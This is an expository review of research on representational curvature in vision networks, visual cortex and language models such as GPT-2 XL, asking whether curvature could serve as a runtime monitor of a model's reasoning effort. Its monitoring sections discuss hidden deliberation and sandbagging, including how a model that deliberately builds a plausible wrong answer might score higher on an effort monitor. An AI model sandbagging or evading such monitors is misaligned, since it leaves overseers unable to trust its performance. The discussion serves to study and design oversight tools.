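# Can the curvature of a model's internal representations show how hard it is reasoning?

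## What curvature measures and what a monitor of effort must do

Representational curvature measures how sharply a neural network's internal state changes direction as the network processes a sequence, such as the frames of a video or the words of a sentence. Researchers first used it to study vision and have since applied it to language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It interests them partly because people who oversee a language model often want to know how much work went into an answer, and the text does not reliably show this. A model can write a page about a problem it solved at once, or do a lot of work to reach an answer and show none of it. If curvature changed when the model had to work harder, a monitor could detect the change while the model was still writing.

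### Tokens, layers and two kinds of path

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer uses information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector it received. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers each. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the top layer's hidden state. To generate text, it picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

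A text of 100 tokens therefore produces a grid of 4,800 hidden states in GPT-2 XL, and two paths through the grid are natural to draw. A token trajectory stays at one layer and moves from token to token, while a layer trajectory stays with one token and moves from the first layer to the last. A layer trajectory can also represent a whole prompt. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at each layer and traces the path of that average across the layers.

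A step in a layer trajectory is what one layer adds to a vector, while a step in a token trajectory is the difference between the vectors of two neighbouring tokens. These definitions imply no relationship between the two curvatures, so a result about one kind of trajectory does not carry over to the other.

The usual wording makes it easy to confuse token trajectories with layer trajectories. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) report that sentences become straighter from the first layers to the middle ones. They mean that the token trajectory at layer 20, for example, is straighter than the token trajectory at layer 1. They did not measure any layer trajectories. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) carefully separate the two kinds of path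 in their own work, but they list the 2023 paper among studies of a single token's path across layers.

The two curvatures can still move together. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured both on the same English stories in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The token trajectory and the layer trajectory both straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence. This result covers only one model and one kind of text, so the two may not agree elsewhere. Whether a word ended its sentence also helped predict both curvatures, well beyond what three graded measures of processing load could explain. A change in punctuation or sentence length could therefore change a monitor's curvature score without any change in how hard the model is working.

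### The formulas

Write $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ for the successive points of a path and $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ for the step from one point to the next. The curvature at a point is the angle between the two steps that meet around it:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

The dot product in the numerator is large when the steps point the same way. Dividing by the lengths of the steps removes the effect of their size and leaves the cosine of the angle between them. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, 90 means a right-angle turn, and 180 means a reversal. The curvature of the whole path is the average of its $n-2$ angles. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) define it this way for video frames in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, and Hosseini and Fedorenko use the same definition with tokens instead of frames.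 Pandey and colleagues apply the formula to layer trajectories and report the result in radians.

Curvature can also be computed as a running average. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, average three successive angles, $C_k = (c_{k-4} + c_{k-3} + c_{k-2})/3$. The last angle, $c_{k-2}$, involves the points $x_{k-2}$, $x_{k-1}$ and $x_k$, so the average needs only the hidden states of the current token and the four before it.

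*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines straightening at layer $p$ as $S^p = C^0 - C^p$, the curvature of the token trajectory at the first layer minus its curvature at layer $p$. If the curvature is 118 degrees at the first layer and 106 at layer 20, the straightening at layer 20 is 12 degrees. Two texts with the same curvature at layer 20 can still differ in straightening because their words gave different curvatures at the first layer.

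Directness, which Gjølbye and colleagues use as their main statistic, is the distance between the two ends of a path divided by the distance travelled:

$$D = \frac{\|x_n - x_1\|}{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\|v_k\|}$$

It runs from 0, for a path that ends where it began, to 1, for a straight line. Other researchers report its inverse, the length-to-chord ratio. Directness and curvature can disagree badly. A walk around a large circle in 100 equal steps turns by only 3.6 degrees at each corner, yet its directness is 0. A staircase of equal steps turns by 90 degrees at every corner, and its directness stays near 0.71 however long it gets. (In most irregular paths directness falls with length, for purely mechanical reasons.)

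Menger curvature takes three points and gives one divided by the radius of the circle that passes through them. For a triangle with sides $a$, $b$, $c$ and area $K$ it equals $4K/(abc)$. Hosseini and colleagues first rescale every step to length 1. With a turn of $\theta$ between the steps, the triangle then has sides 1, 1 and $2\cos(\theta/2)$ and an area of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin\theta$, so that

$$\kappa = \frac{2\sin\theta}{2\cos(\theta/2)} = 2\sin(\theta/2).$$

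This value rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the angle goes from 0 to 180 degrees, so for any three points it gives exactly the same information as the angle. Averages over many triples can differ a little because the sine flattens out at large angles, but the two measures are almost guaranteed to agree, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

Gjølbye and colleagues compute Menger curvature without rescaling, which gives a different quantity. It halves when all the distances double, so it depends on both the bend of the path and the size of the steps. The researchers report its standard deviation along the path, which they call curvature variability. This is zero for a path that bends by the same amount everywhere, however strongly it bends.

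The points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) illustrate all of these measures. The steps between them are (1,0) and (0,1). Their dot product is 0, so the curvature is 90 degrees. The path has length 2 and its ends are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so the directness is 0.71. The circle through the three points has a radius of 0.71, which gives a Menger curvature of 1.41, the same as $2\sin 45°$.

### How straight is straight?

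In a space of a thousand or more dimensions, a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last, has a curvature of about 90 degrees. *Two-dimensional Brownian motion with dependent components* (2024) treats the flat case, where independent steps produce turning angles spread symmetrically around 90 degrees and a single turn can be almost any angle. The spread narrows as the number of dimensions grows. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates that the cosine between two random vectors of 384 numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt{384} \approx 0.05$, which puts the angle within about 3 degrees of 90. For the 1,600 numbers of GPT-2 XL, the same rule gives 1.4 degrees. The scatter is wider if a few directions carry most of the variation, because the effective number of dimensions is then smaller.

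Suppose instead that each hidden state were drawn independently from the same distribution. In high dimension, any two such points are nearly the same distance apart, so three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its inner angles are about 60 degrees, so a path along two of its sides turns by about 180 − 60 = 120 degrees. The dot product of the two steps gives the same angle. The middle point enters the first step with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so the expected dot product is $-\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a point. Each step has an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2$, so the cosine of the turning angle is about −1/2. The path tends to turn back because, after a random jump, the next random point probably lies back towards the middle of the cloud.

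Real hidden states fall between and beyond these cases. Take a stationary sequence, one whose statistics do not change along the text, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations between states one and two tokens apart. Multiplying out the steps gives

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{2r_1 - 1 - r_2}{2(1 - r_1)} = -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2(1 - r_1)}.$$

| Correlation one token apart | Two tokens apart | Cosine | Curvature |
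|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 120° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 120° |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 104° |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.05 | 93° |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.50 | 60° |

The second row describes states that share a constant component, such as an unchanging topic, which cancels out of every step and leaves the curvature of noise. In the third row the shared component drifts, so each state resembles the next more than the one after that, and the curvature drops to about 104 degrees. This drop requires only a memory that fades by half with each token, not planning or extrapolation. Fading at a constant rate, as in the third and fourth rows, can bring the curvature down towards 90 degrees but never below it. To get below 90, $r_1$ must exceed the average of 1 and $r_2$, which happens when the path is smooth and keeps a similar direction for a while.

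This affects how to read almost every result about token trajectories. Hosseini and Fedorenko plot their sentence curvatures on scales from 100 to 130 degrees, so a "straighter" path in their results is less jagged than noise but still turns back on itself more than a random walk does. They acknowledge the alternative explanation that a model trained to predict text may benefit from context that changes slowly, and that straighter paths may be a by-product.

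Without a baseline, noise can be mistaken for a finding. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) follows hidden states from one turn of a multi-turn task to the next and finds that the cosine between successive changes is mostly negative. It interprets this as the model reversing its previous direction. But unrelated states would give a cosine of about −0.5, so the negative sign alone cannot support that interpretation. The differences the paper finds between successful and failed attempts might still be meaningful.

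The sensible baseline for the turning angle in a layer trajectory is 90 degrees, because each layer adds one step and unrelated steps behave like a random walk. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this baseline to look for unusual turning angles.

Measured curvature also depends on how often the path is sampled. Gjølbye and colleagues record the hidden state at every tenth token. On a path whose correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each token, curvature is 93 degrees when measured at every token and 109 degrees at every tenth. Projection changes curvature even more. In one example from Hénaff and colleagues, the pixels of a six-frame video trace a path with a curvature of 83 degrees in the full space and 34 degrees in a two-dimensional projection. Absolute values from different studies are therefore seldom comparable, and plots of smooth curves through "representation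 space" are poor evidence about curvature.

### Three meanings of effort

Measuring effort with curvature requires a definition of effort. In this literature, "effort" can mean the difficulty of the task, the amount of text the model writes, or how late in its computation it settles on the answer, and one of these can easily be high while another is low.

Difficulty is a property of a task relative to a population of solvers. Gjølbye and colleagues estimate it from repeated attempts by 32 models. They assume that model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The resulting scale agreed only moderately with existing labels such as contest ratings,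 with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.56, so even difficulty has no single measure.

The amount of text a model writes is easy to count. Many recent models are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought (their working) before they answer. These models usually write more on harder problems, but they sometimes write thousands of unnecessary tokens on easy ones.

How late the answer settles is closest to what most people mean by working hard, but it is the hardest to observe. Within a single pass through the network, the logit lens applies the model's final read-out step to the hidden states of earlier layers, showing at which layer the eventual answer becomes the most likely one. Over a chain of thought, one can cut the text off at various points, ask for an answer each time, and see when it stops changing. A model that has memorised the solution to an olympiad problem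 might score high on difficulty and very low on lateness, while its score on length could be anything.

That last case is recall, in which the model produces an answer that was stored in training or appears in the prompt, without working it out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it requires already knowing the term "appeal to ignorance", which can't be derived from the question. The paper defines reasoning, by contrast, as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. The boundary between the two depends on what the model has seen before. The paper suggests that after three school mathematics problems of some type, a fourth may still require reasoning, but after 10,000, the next can be little more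 than completing a familiar pattern.

Shortcutting means getting the rewarded answer by an easier method than solving the task, such as picking the option whose wording resembles correct options elsewhere in a test. The model may still do real computation, but not the computation the examiner intended.

Hidden deliberation is computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the text. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a search whose number of steps grows with the problem. Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit. A model can still do a good deal of work within a single pass, and a monitor of effort would be most valuable there because a reader cannot see that work in the text.

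Sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, could raise or lower an effort score. A model that gives up early would score low, while one that solves the problem and then constructs a plausible wrong answer might score higher than an honest one.

### What a monitor needs

A runtime monitor has to produce its score while the model is generating, using only the tokens so far, so a correlation across hundreds of finished texts is not enough to establish one. The running curvature of King and colleagues meets this requirement, as does straightening if it is computed over a recent window. Directness can be computed at any moment, but any correction that uses the final length of the text has to wait for the end. Gjølbye and colleagues found that saving hidden states slowed generation substantially, and their archive fills about 3 terabytes. A monitor could avoid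 most of the storage by computing each angle during generation and discarding the states. It would still need access to the model's internals, so people who can reach the model only through a company's API couldn't use it.

The monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and this threshold must be set in advance on other data. Researchers who choose the best layer, window and threshold after seeing the results will overstate how well the score works. Operators also need to know what fraction of real cases the monitor misses at that threshold and what fraction of ordinary runs it flags.

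Most papers report something weaker, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if three runs with real reasoning score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two runs of recall score 0.5 and 0.3, the reasoning run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

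AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it reveals little about how a monitor would perform in deployment, especially when the target behaviour is rare. Suppose a model sandbags in 1 run out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be right. Measuring error rates also requires labelled examples, and for recall from memory or hidden deliberation the labels have to come from an indirect sign, such as whether the problem appeared in the training data.

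Finally, the score must add information to signals that cost nothing. One is the number of tokens written so far. Another is next-token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. The entropy is 0 bits if the model is sure of the next token and 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely. The surprisal of a token that has appeared is $-\log_2 p$, which is high when the token was unexpected. The model already computes these probabilities to generate text. To show that curvature is worth measuring, one would predict the target (recall versus reasoning, say) from length and entropy alone, then add curvature and check whether the prediction improves on new cases. King and colleagues use the same design to predict entropy, first from the overall frequency of tokens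 alone and then with curvature added, and measure how much the prediction improves.

A stronger rival to curvature is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts one property from a hidden state. It computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers, $w \cdot x + b$, with weights fitted on labelled examples, and it can run at every token with very little compute. Pandey and colleagues object that probes require the analyst to specify in advance what to look for, whereas a path statistic needs no labels. That is a fair advantage in exploratory work, but a smaller one in a monitor, where someone has to collect labelled cases anyway to set the threshold.

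Path statistics and probes also use different information from the hidden states. Curvature and directness depend only on angles and distances, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated or shifted, so they ignore where the states lie and which way they point, which is the information a probe uses. A path statistic could therefore detect something that a probe misses, but it also discards most of what the hidden states contain.

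## Natural videos in visual perception, visual cortex and vision networks

Research on curvature began with a problem in vision. When a camera pans across a lawn, each pixel brightens and darkens as blades of grass pass over it. The motion is simple, but the video follows a jagged path through the space of pixel values, so repeating the last step of that path predicts the next frame poorly. *Perceptual straightening of natural videos* (Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli, 2019) proposed that the visual system turns this path into a straighter one, on which repeating the last step would work.

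### Curvature from human judgements

Nobody can directly observe how a person represents a frame, so the researchers measured how easily people told frames apart. On each trial, an observer saw three images in a row and said whether the middle one matched the first or the last. The more often observers answer correctly for a pair of frames, the further apart the two frames must be in perception. The researchers expressed this distance as the separation between the two frames divided by the spread of the observer's internal noise.

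A full set of distances determines every angle in the path. If neighbouring frames are $a$ and $b$ apart, and the first and third frames are $e$ apart, the curvature $\theta$ at the middle frame satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{e^2 - a^2 - b^2}{2ab}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, the path is straight if $e = 2$, turns by 90 degrees if $e \approx 1.41$ and by 120 degrees if $e = 1$. Individual judgements are noisy, so the researchers inferred the most probable path from all of them together.

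They tested three predictions. The first was that natural videos, which are highly curved in pixels, would be straighter in perception, and they were, by about 30 degrees on average. The second was that artificial sequences that are straight in pixels, such as a fade from one frame to another, would become more curved. They did, but this is weak evidence on its own, because almost any nonlinear transformation would bend a straight path. The third prediction, which deals with this problem, was that naturalistic sequences that are also straight in pixels would bend less than the artificial ones, and they did.

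### Recordings from visual cortex

In 2021 Hénaff and colleagues looked for the same effect in the brain. They recorded from seven populations of up to a few dozen neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of four anaesthetised macaques. V1 is the first cortical area to process most visual input. They showed the animals 20 natural sequences, made from ten short clips at two magnifications each, and 20 unnatural ones, each of which faded from the first frame of a natural sequence to its last.

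The monkeys saw the frames of each film one at a time, for 200 milliseconds each, in random order and with a blank screen in between. The researchers then put the responses back into film order. This removed any consistent contribution from neurons that detect motion or adapt to earlier images, so any straightening had to come from the way V1 encodes a still picture.

Estimating curvature from such recordings is difficult because neurons respond differently each time the same image appears, and they share some of this noise. When the researchers ignored the shared noise, many of their curvature estimates rose or fell dramatically. So for each recording, they simulated a population with the same noise whose responses followed a path as curved as the video's path in pixel space. They reported how far the real estimate was below or above the simulated one.

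The median difference was −9.9 degrees for natural clips (127 datasets, each containing one population's responses to one clip) and +24.4 degrees for fades (119 datasets). In one example, the curvature of a fade was 6 degrees in the simulation and 88 degrees in the real neurons.

The average effect is clear, but only 23 of the 127 natural datasets were significantly straighter than their own simulation. A monitor has to work on one case at a time, so it would need a much larger effect or much less noise. Densely textured clips straightened more than clips of isolated objects, and straightening was stronger where neurons fired more.

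Natural clips that straightened strongly at one magnification tended to do so at the other (a correlation of 0.80), so their straightening was at least repeatable. For fades, the correlation was only 0.23 and not significant. A simple model of V1 neurons, fitted to their responses to gratings and noise patterns, predicted fairly well which natural clips would straighten most. It relied mainly on complex cells, which respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. But it predicted a median change of only −0.6 degrees, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

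Straightening is 10 degrees in V1 and 30 in human perception, perhaps because the electrodes missed the most responsive neurons or because later areas straighten the path further. Nguyen, Bai and colleagues also found straightening in the next area, V2 (*The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*).

### Which artificial networks straighten videos

Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli found that AlexNet, an early network trained to classify photographs, did not straighten natural videos. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) tested many other networks in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*. They fed each network a video frame by frame and subtracted the curvature of the pixels from the curvature at each layer.

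Ordinary image classifiers made the videos more curved. So did standard vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, and versions of them trained without labels by a method called DINO. The networks that straightened videos were mostly classifiers with adversarial training, in which an algorithm makes tiny changes to an image that cause the network to misclassify it, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2022) also found straightening in networks that are robust to small image changes.

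Robustness alone does not explain the result. Networks built to tolerate blurred, noisy or shifted images did not straighten videos in the same way. A network with a simulated V1 as its first stage also did not, although others had reported that it resists adversarial attacks better than a standard network. Its V1 stage straightened the path, but curvature then rose far above that of the pixels. Removing the noise that the V1 stage adds reduced this rise but did not eliminate it.

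The change in curvature also depended on the task. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 networks that label every pixel of an image, and all of them increased curvature, even those with adversarial training. PredNet learns to predict the next frame of a video, and its output had about the same curvature as its input. This is expected, since a perfect predictor would output the video itself. Training a network to predict therefore does not guarantee a straight path at every layer, even though prediction was the original reason to expect one.

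All these image networks process each frame separately. Networks that take in several frames at once can also use the order of events. Zonneveld (2025) found that straightening emerged in the late layers of convolutional video networks, which combine information from nearby pixels and frames. Global attention, which lets every part of a video influence every other, disrupted straightening. A follow-up, *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2026), compares trained and untrained image and video networks that use either convolution or global attention.

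### Straightness as a training objective

In *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024) trained networks directly to produce straight paths. Their loss is the negative of the average cosine of the turning angle, so it reaches its minimum of −1 when every path is straight. A network could reach this minimum by moving along the same line whatever the video contained, so they added one penalty for outputs that vary too little and another for outputs that duplicate each other.

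One set of training videos showed handwritten digits that moved, grew, shrank or rotated at a steady rate for 20 frames. The trained network's paths became straighter from layer to layer. Its output revealed each digit's identity, and also its position, size and orientation, none of which the training had labelled. Extrapolating in a straight line,

$$z_{t+2} = 2z_{t+1} - z_t,$$

predicted these properties in the next frame almost as well as the researchers could read them from the current one. The predictions failed where a digit bounced off the edge or suddenly began to shrink.

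The researchers also trained with the same objective on shuffled frames, and the resulting representations were poor at revealing these properties. Straightening helps only if the order of the frames has some predictable structure. The objective also needs penalties to prevent trivial solutions, so a straight path alone doesn't prove that a network has learned anything about its input.

### Curvature as a detector of AI-generated video

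*AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening* (Internò, Geirhos and colleagues, 2025) presents ReStraV, the closest precedent for a curvature-based monitor. ReStraV samples 24 frames from two seconds of video and passes each through DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The final layer outputs a vector of 75,648 numbers for each frame, so a video becomes a path of 24 points, with 23 steps and 22 turning angles.

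ReStraV summarises the path in 21 numbers: the first seven step lengths, the first six angles, and the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each set. A small neural network uses these to classify the video as real or generated. The dataset had 50,000 real videos and 50,000 from five generators, half for training and half for testing. The network was 94.17 percent accurate (the abstract gives 97.17), with an AUROC of 0.986. Logistic regression on the same 21 numbers was 89 percent accurate.

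The paper describes the test set as balanced, but its precision figures fit a set with about five generated videos for every real one. That ratio hardly affects the accuracy of the main classifier, which does equally well on both kinds. It raises the accuracy of the random forest, another method tested, from 89 percent when both kinds count equally to the reported 94 percent.

| Test | ReStraV accuracy | Comparison |
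|---|---|---|
| Four generators seen in training | 97.05% | VideoSwin, a video network: 77.91% |
| Two generators left out of training | 89.45% | VideoSwin: 62.44% |
| Sora, left out of training | 80.05% | VideoSwin: 60.70% |
| GenVidBench, a public benchmark | 93.01% | MViT V2, a video network: 79.90% |
| Sora against matched real videos | 99.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chatbot model: 55.6% |

The last row tests curvature most directly, because it uses no trained classifier. Each pair consisted of a real video of a physical event and a generated one that began from the same frames. Internò and colleagues guessed that the video with the higher mean curvature was the generated one.

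ReStraV relies on the difference in curvature between real and generated videos, not on how much a network straightens videos. Across 14 image and video networks, the amount of straightening had almost no correlation (−0.13) with how well the network separated real from generated videos. Models inspired by human vision straightened videos the most, but they straightened both kinds and left the real ones slightly more curved than the generated ones. In DINOv2, generated videos were about 45 degrees more curved than real ones.

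Later work gives reasons to doubt that the difference comes mainly from unnatural motion. *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, 2026) attributes much of the performance of four detectors to how they sample and preprocess videos. The performance of all four fell to nearly chance on a dataset in which generated videos had at least as much motion as the real ones.

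ReStraV needs 12 frames per second, so it repeats frames when a video has fewer. A repeated frame produces a step of length zero, for which the turning angle is undefined. According to *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Michels and colleagues found that a single feature that detects these repeats comes close to ReStraV's accuracy.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this explanation on GenVidBench, using a logistic regression on ReStraV's 21 features. Most of the generated clips they examined ran at 8 to 10 frames per second and the real ones at 30, so only generated clips had repeated frames. When they converted every clip to 8 frames per second with the same compression, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The same features scored 0.59 at telling two collections of real videos apart. Curvature may still help detect generated videos, because the conversion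 may also have erased some traces of generation, and the score after conversion was 0.78 on a second benchmark.

The threshold was just as fragile. One set to flag 5 percent of the real clips in the second benchmark flagged 72 percent of them after they were resampled to 8 frames per second. In a separate comparison in *VideoVeritas* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), ReStraV caught only 10 percent of generated videos on average. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since *MTOR* (2026) detects generated videos by looking for motion that is too regular.

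The results from matched pairs are harder to dismiss because both videos show the same scene. But two videos that start from the same frame could still differ in frame rate or compression, so these results need the same check.

ReStraV's task is also easier than monitoring reasoning effort. It detects whether a camera or a generator made a video, which is a property of the input. DINOv2 performs the same amount of computation on every frame, so a difference in curvature can come only from what the frames contain. A language model's hidden states reflect both the text and the work the model is doing on it, and a monitor of effort has to separate the two.

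Labels are also much easier to obtain for video. Anyone who runs a video generator knows that its output is generated, so Internò and colleagues could use 50,000 such examples, whereas labels for recall in a language model have to come from indirect signs. Chains of thought also vary in length, from perhaps 200 tokens to 20,000, while every ReStraV path has 24 points. The equivalent of a matched pair would be two runs in which a model writes the same text but reasons harder in one than in the other, which would be very hard to produce on purpose.

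## Sentences in language models

If the visual system straightens its input to make prediction easier, language models might do the same, since they are trained to predict the next token. Hosseini and Fedorenko tested this idea in 2023 with four experiments, mostly on GPT-2 XL, and later work on curvature in language models builds on their results.

### From the first layer to the middle layers

In the first experiment, researchers ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words from books, newspapers and websites through GPT-2 XL. For each sentence, they averaged the turning angles of its token trajectory at every layer. Curvature fell from the first layer to the middle ones, where every sentence was straighter than at the start. In the later layers, some sentences stayed straight and others became more curved again. The researchers suggest that the later increase occurs because the model eventually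 has to turn its hidden states back into words.

The layered structure alone might straighten paths, so the researchers repeated the measurement on a GPT-2 XL with random, untrained weights. In that model, curvature showed no systematic change from layer to layer. They also compared the 300 sentences, out of 8,408, that straightened most in each model. Selecting the top 300 from both models makes the comparison fair, because those sentences would seem to straighten a lot even if the variation were random. The two groups' curvature differed clearly after layer 10.

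The average drop in curvature is small, about 8 degrees according to Hosseini and Fedorenko's conference poster. Curvature starts at about 120 degrees, so it falls to about 112 in the middle layers. For comparison with chance, the researchers also generated 8,408 paths of 6 to 19 random points in 1,600 dimensions. Their curvature averaged 119.99 degrees, and nearly all fell between 118 and 122. By this measure, the first layer of GPT-2 XL resembles a series of unrelated points, and the middle layers are about a quarter of the way from there to a random walk, which has a curvature of 90 degrees.

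It is hard to see how a path with turns of 112 degrees could help with prediction by extrapolation. Suppose all steps have length 1 and the model guesses the next state by repeating the last step. The guess misses by

$$\|v_{k+1} - v_k\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta} = 2\sin(\theta/2),$$

which is 1.73 at 120 degrees and 1.66 at 112. Guessing that the state will not move at all misses by only 1. Repeating the last step becomes the better guess only below 60 degrees, and no layer of GPT-2 XL comes close to that. The model could still extrapolate along a few directions that matter for the next word while the other directions add jaggedness. An angle computed over all 1,600 dimensions would not reveal this.

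### Larger models and more training text

The second experiment compared five models of the GPT-2 family, from 82 million parameters and 6 layers to 1,558 million parameters and 48 layers. Larger models straightened the same sentences more, and the largest drop in curvature in each model grew roughly with the logarithm of its size.

The researchers then trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The copy trained on 1 million words barely straightened sentences. Straightening increased at 10 million words and again at 100 million, and the layer with the largest drop in curvature moved deeper into the network. Training on 1 billion words brought no further gain.

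Straightening plateaued, but Hosseini and Fedorenko note that absolute curvature kept falling with more training text, so curvature in the first layer must have fallen too.

Hosseini and Fedorenko hypothesise that larger and better-trained models predict better because of greater straightening. Their evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, and the five sizes also differ in depth and width. A later experiment by King and colleagues counts against a simple version of the claim. They trained small GPT-2 models with an added penalty on curvature in two middle layers. The paths in the middle layers became straighter, but prediction loss on new text stayed about the same.

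### Slowly changing context

Hosseini and Fedorenko leave open whether learning to predict the next word directly favours hidden states that move in straight lines, or whether straighter paths are a side effect of tracking slowly changing context, such as the topic.

The second explanation needs very little to produce the measured angle. If the correlation between hidden states fades at a constant rate, so that $r_2 = r_1^2$, the formula for stationary sequences reduces to

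$$\cos\theta \approx -\frac{1 - r_1}{2}.$$

A weak trace of the previous word would then be enough to produce a curvature of 112 degrees, which requires a correlation of only 0.25 between neighbouring tokens and 0.06 between tokens two apart.

The researchers also disabled parts of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Disabling attention in an early layer reduced the straightening, while disabling a feed-forward module did not. Straightening therefore depends on information from earlier tokens, as we would expect under either explanation.

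BERT is more informative because it is trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, not to predict the next word from the previous ones alone. According to the supplement to the 2023 paper, curvature in BERT-large falls in the later layers, where it also correlates with surprisal. The poster emphasises that the pattern differs from the one in GPT-style models. Both descriptions can be true, and a late drop in BERT would suggest that some straightening can occur without training on next-word prediction.

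*Priors in Time* (2025) gives some support to the idea that context changes slowly. It splits each hidden state into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In a small Gemma model, it finds that the predictable part moves smoothly from token to token. A preliminary check on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result. However, the smoothness appears in low-dimensional maps of the states, which can make jagged paths look straight.

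Hosseini and Fedorenko propose separating the two explanations by training models on artificial sequences and varying how far back the useful context reaches. If paths straighten even when only the last element or two help to predict the next, the pressure to predict is enough to explain the straightening. If they straighten only when the useful context is long, slow context is the better explanation. None of the follow-up studies described below ran this experiment.

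The test in human brains is also inconclusive, because the researchers used slow change in brain activity as a sign of straightness. In *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of two people who heard the same ten-minute story ten times. The scans were too noisy to give reliable turning angles, so they averaged the activity in each of four brain regions into a single signal and estimated how strongly each value depended on the one before.

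They justified this with simulated paths, whose curvature fell from 120 towards 90 degrees as the dependence grew, as the formula predicts. In both people, the dependence was weaker in the auditory cortex, which processes sound early, than in the three higher regions, even when the researchers compared parts of the regions with similar amounts of noise. This is good evidence that higher language areas change more slowly. But a single averaged signal has no direction to turn in, so the claim about straighter paths rests on the simulation, where only slowness could straighten a path.

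### How far the result replicates

The original researchers found the same pattern in a second set of 8,408 web text samples and in three other trained models, Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and RWKV. RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Untrained versions of these models did not show the pattern. King and colleagues, who include both researchers from the 2023 paper, later found the lowest curvature near layer 23 of GPT-2 XL and in the middle of Pythia-2.8B.

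The largest model in this line of work is Gemma-2-27B. Hosseini and colleagues gave it 600 narrative passages, both in natural form and with each passage's tokens shuffled. In natural text, straightening rose from the early layers to a peak in layers 15 to 25 and then declined. It was much weaker in shuffled text.

Both versions contain the same tokens, so vocabulary cannot explain the difference, but slowly changing context can. In a shuffled passage, a token is no more closely related to its neighbour than to a token further away, so $r_1 = r_2$ for the input and the formula gives 120 degrees, as it does for noise. Shuffling removes both predictability and gradual change, so this control cannot show which of them straightens the path.

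The main independent replication is *Layer by Layer* by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), which applies the same formula to Wikipedia text of at least 30 tokens. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had lower curvature. As Pythia-410M trained, its curvature fell mainly in the middle layers. These results support the first two experiments, with different text and a different family of models. In BERT-base and in Mamba, another recurrent design, the measures changed less from layer to layer than in Pythia.

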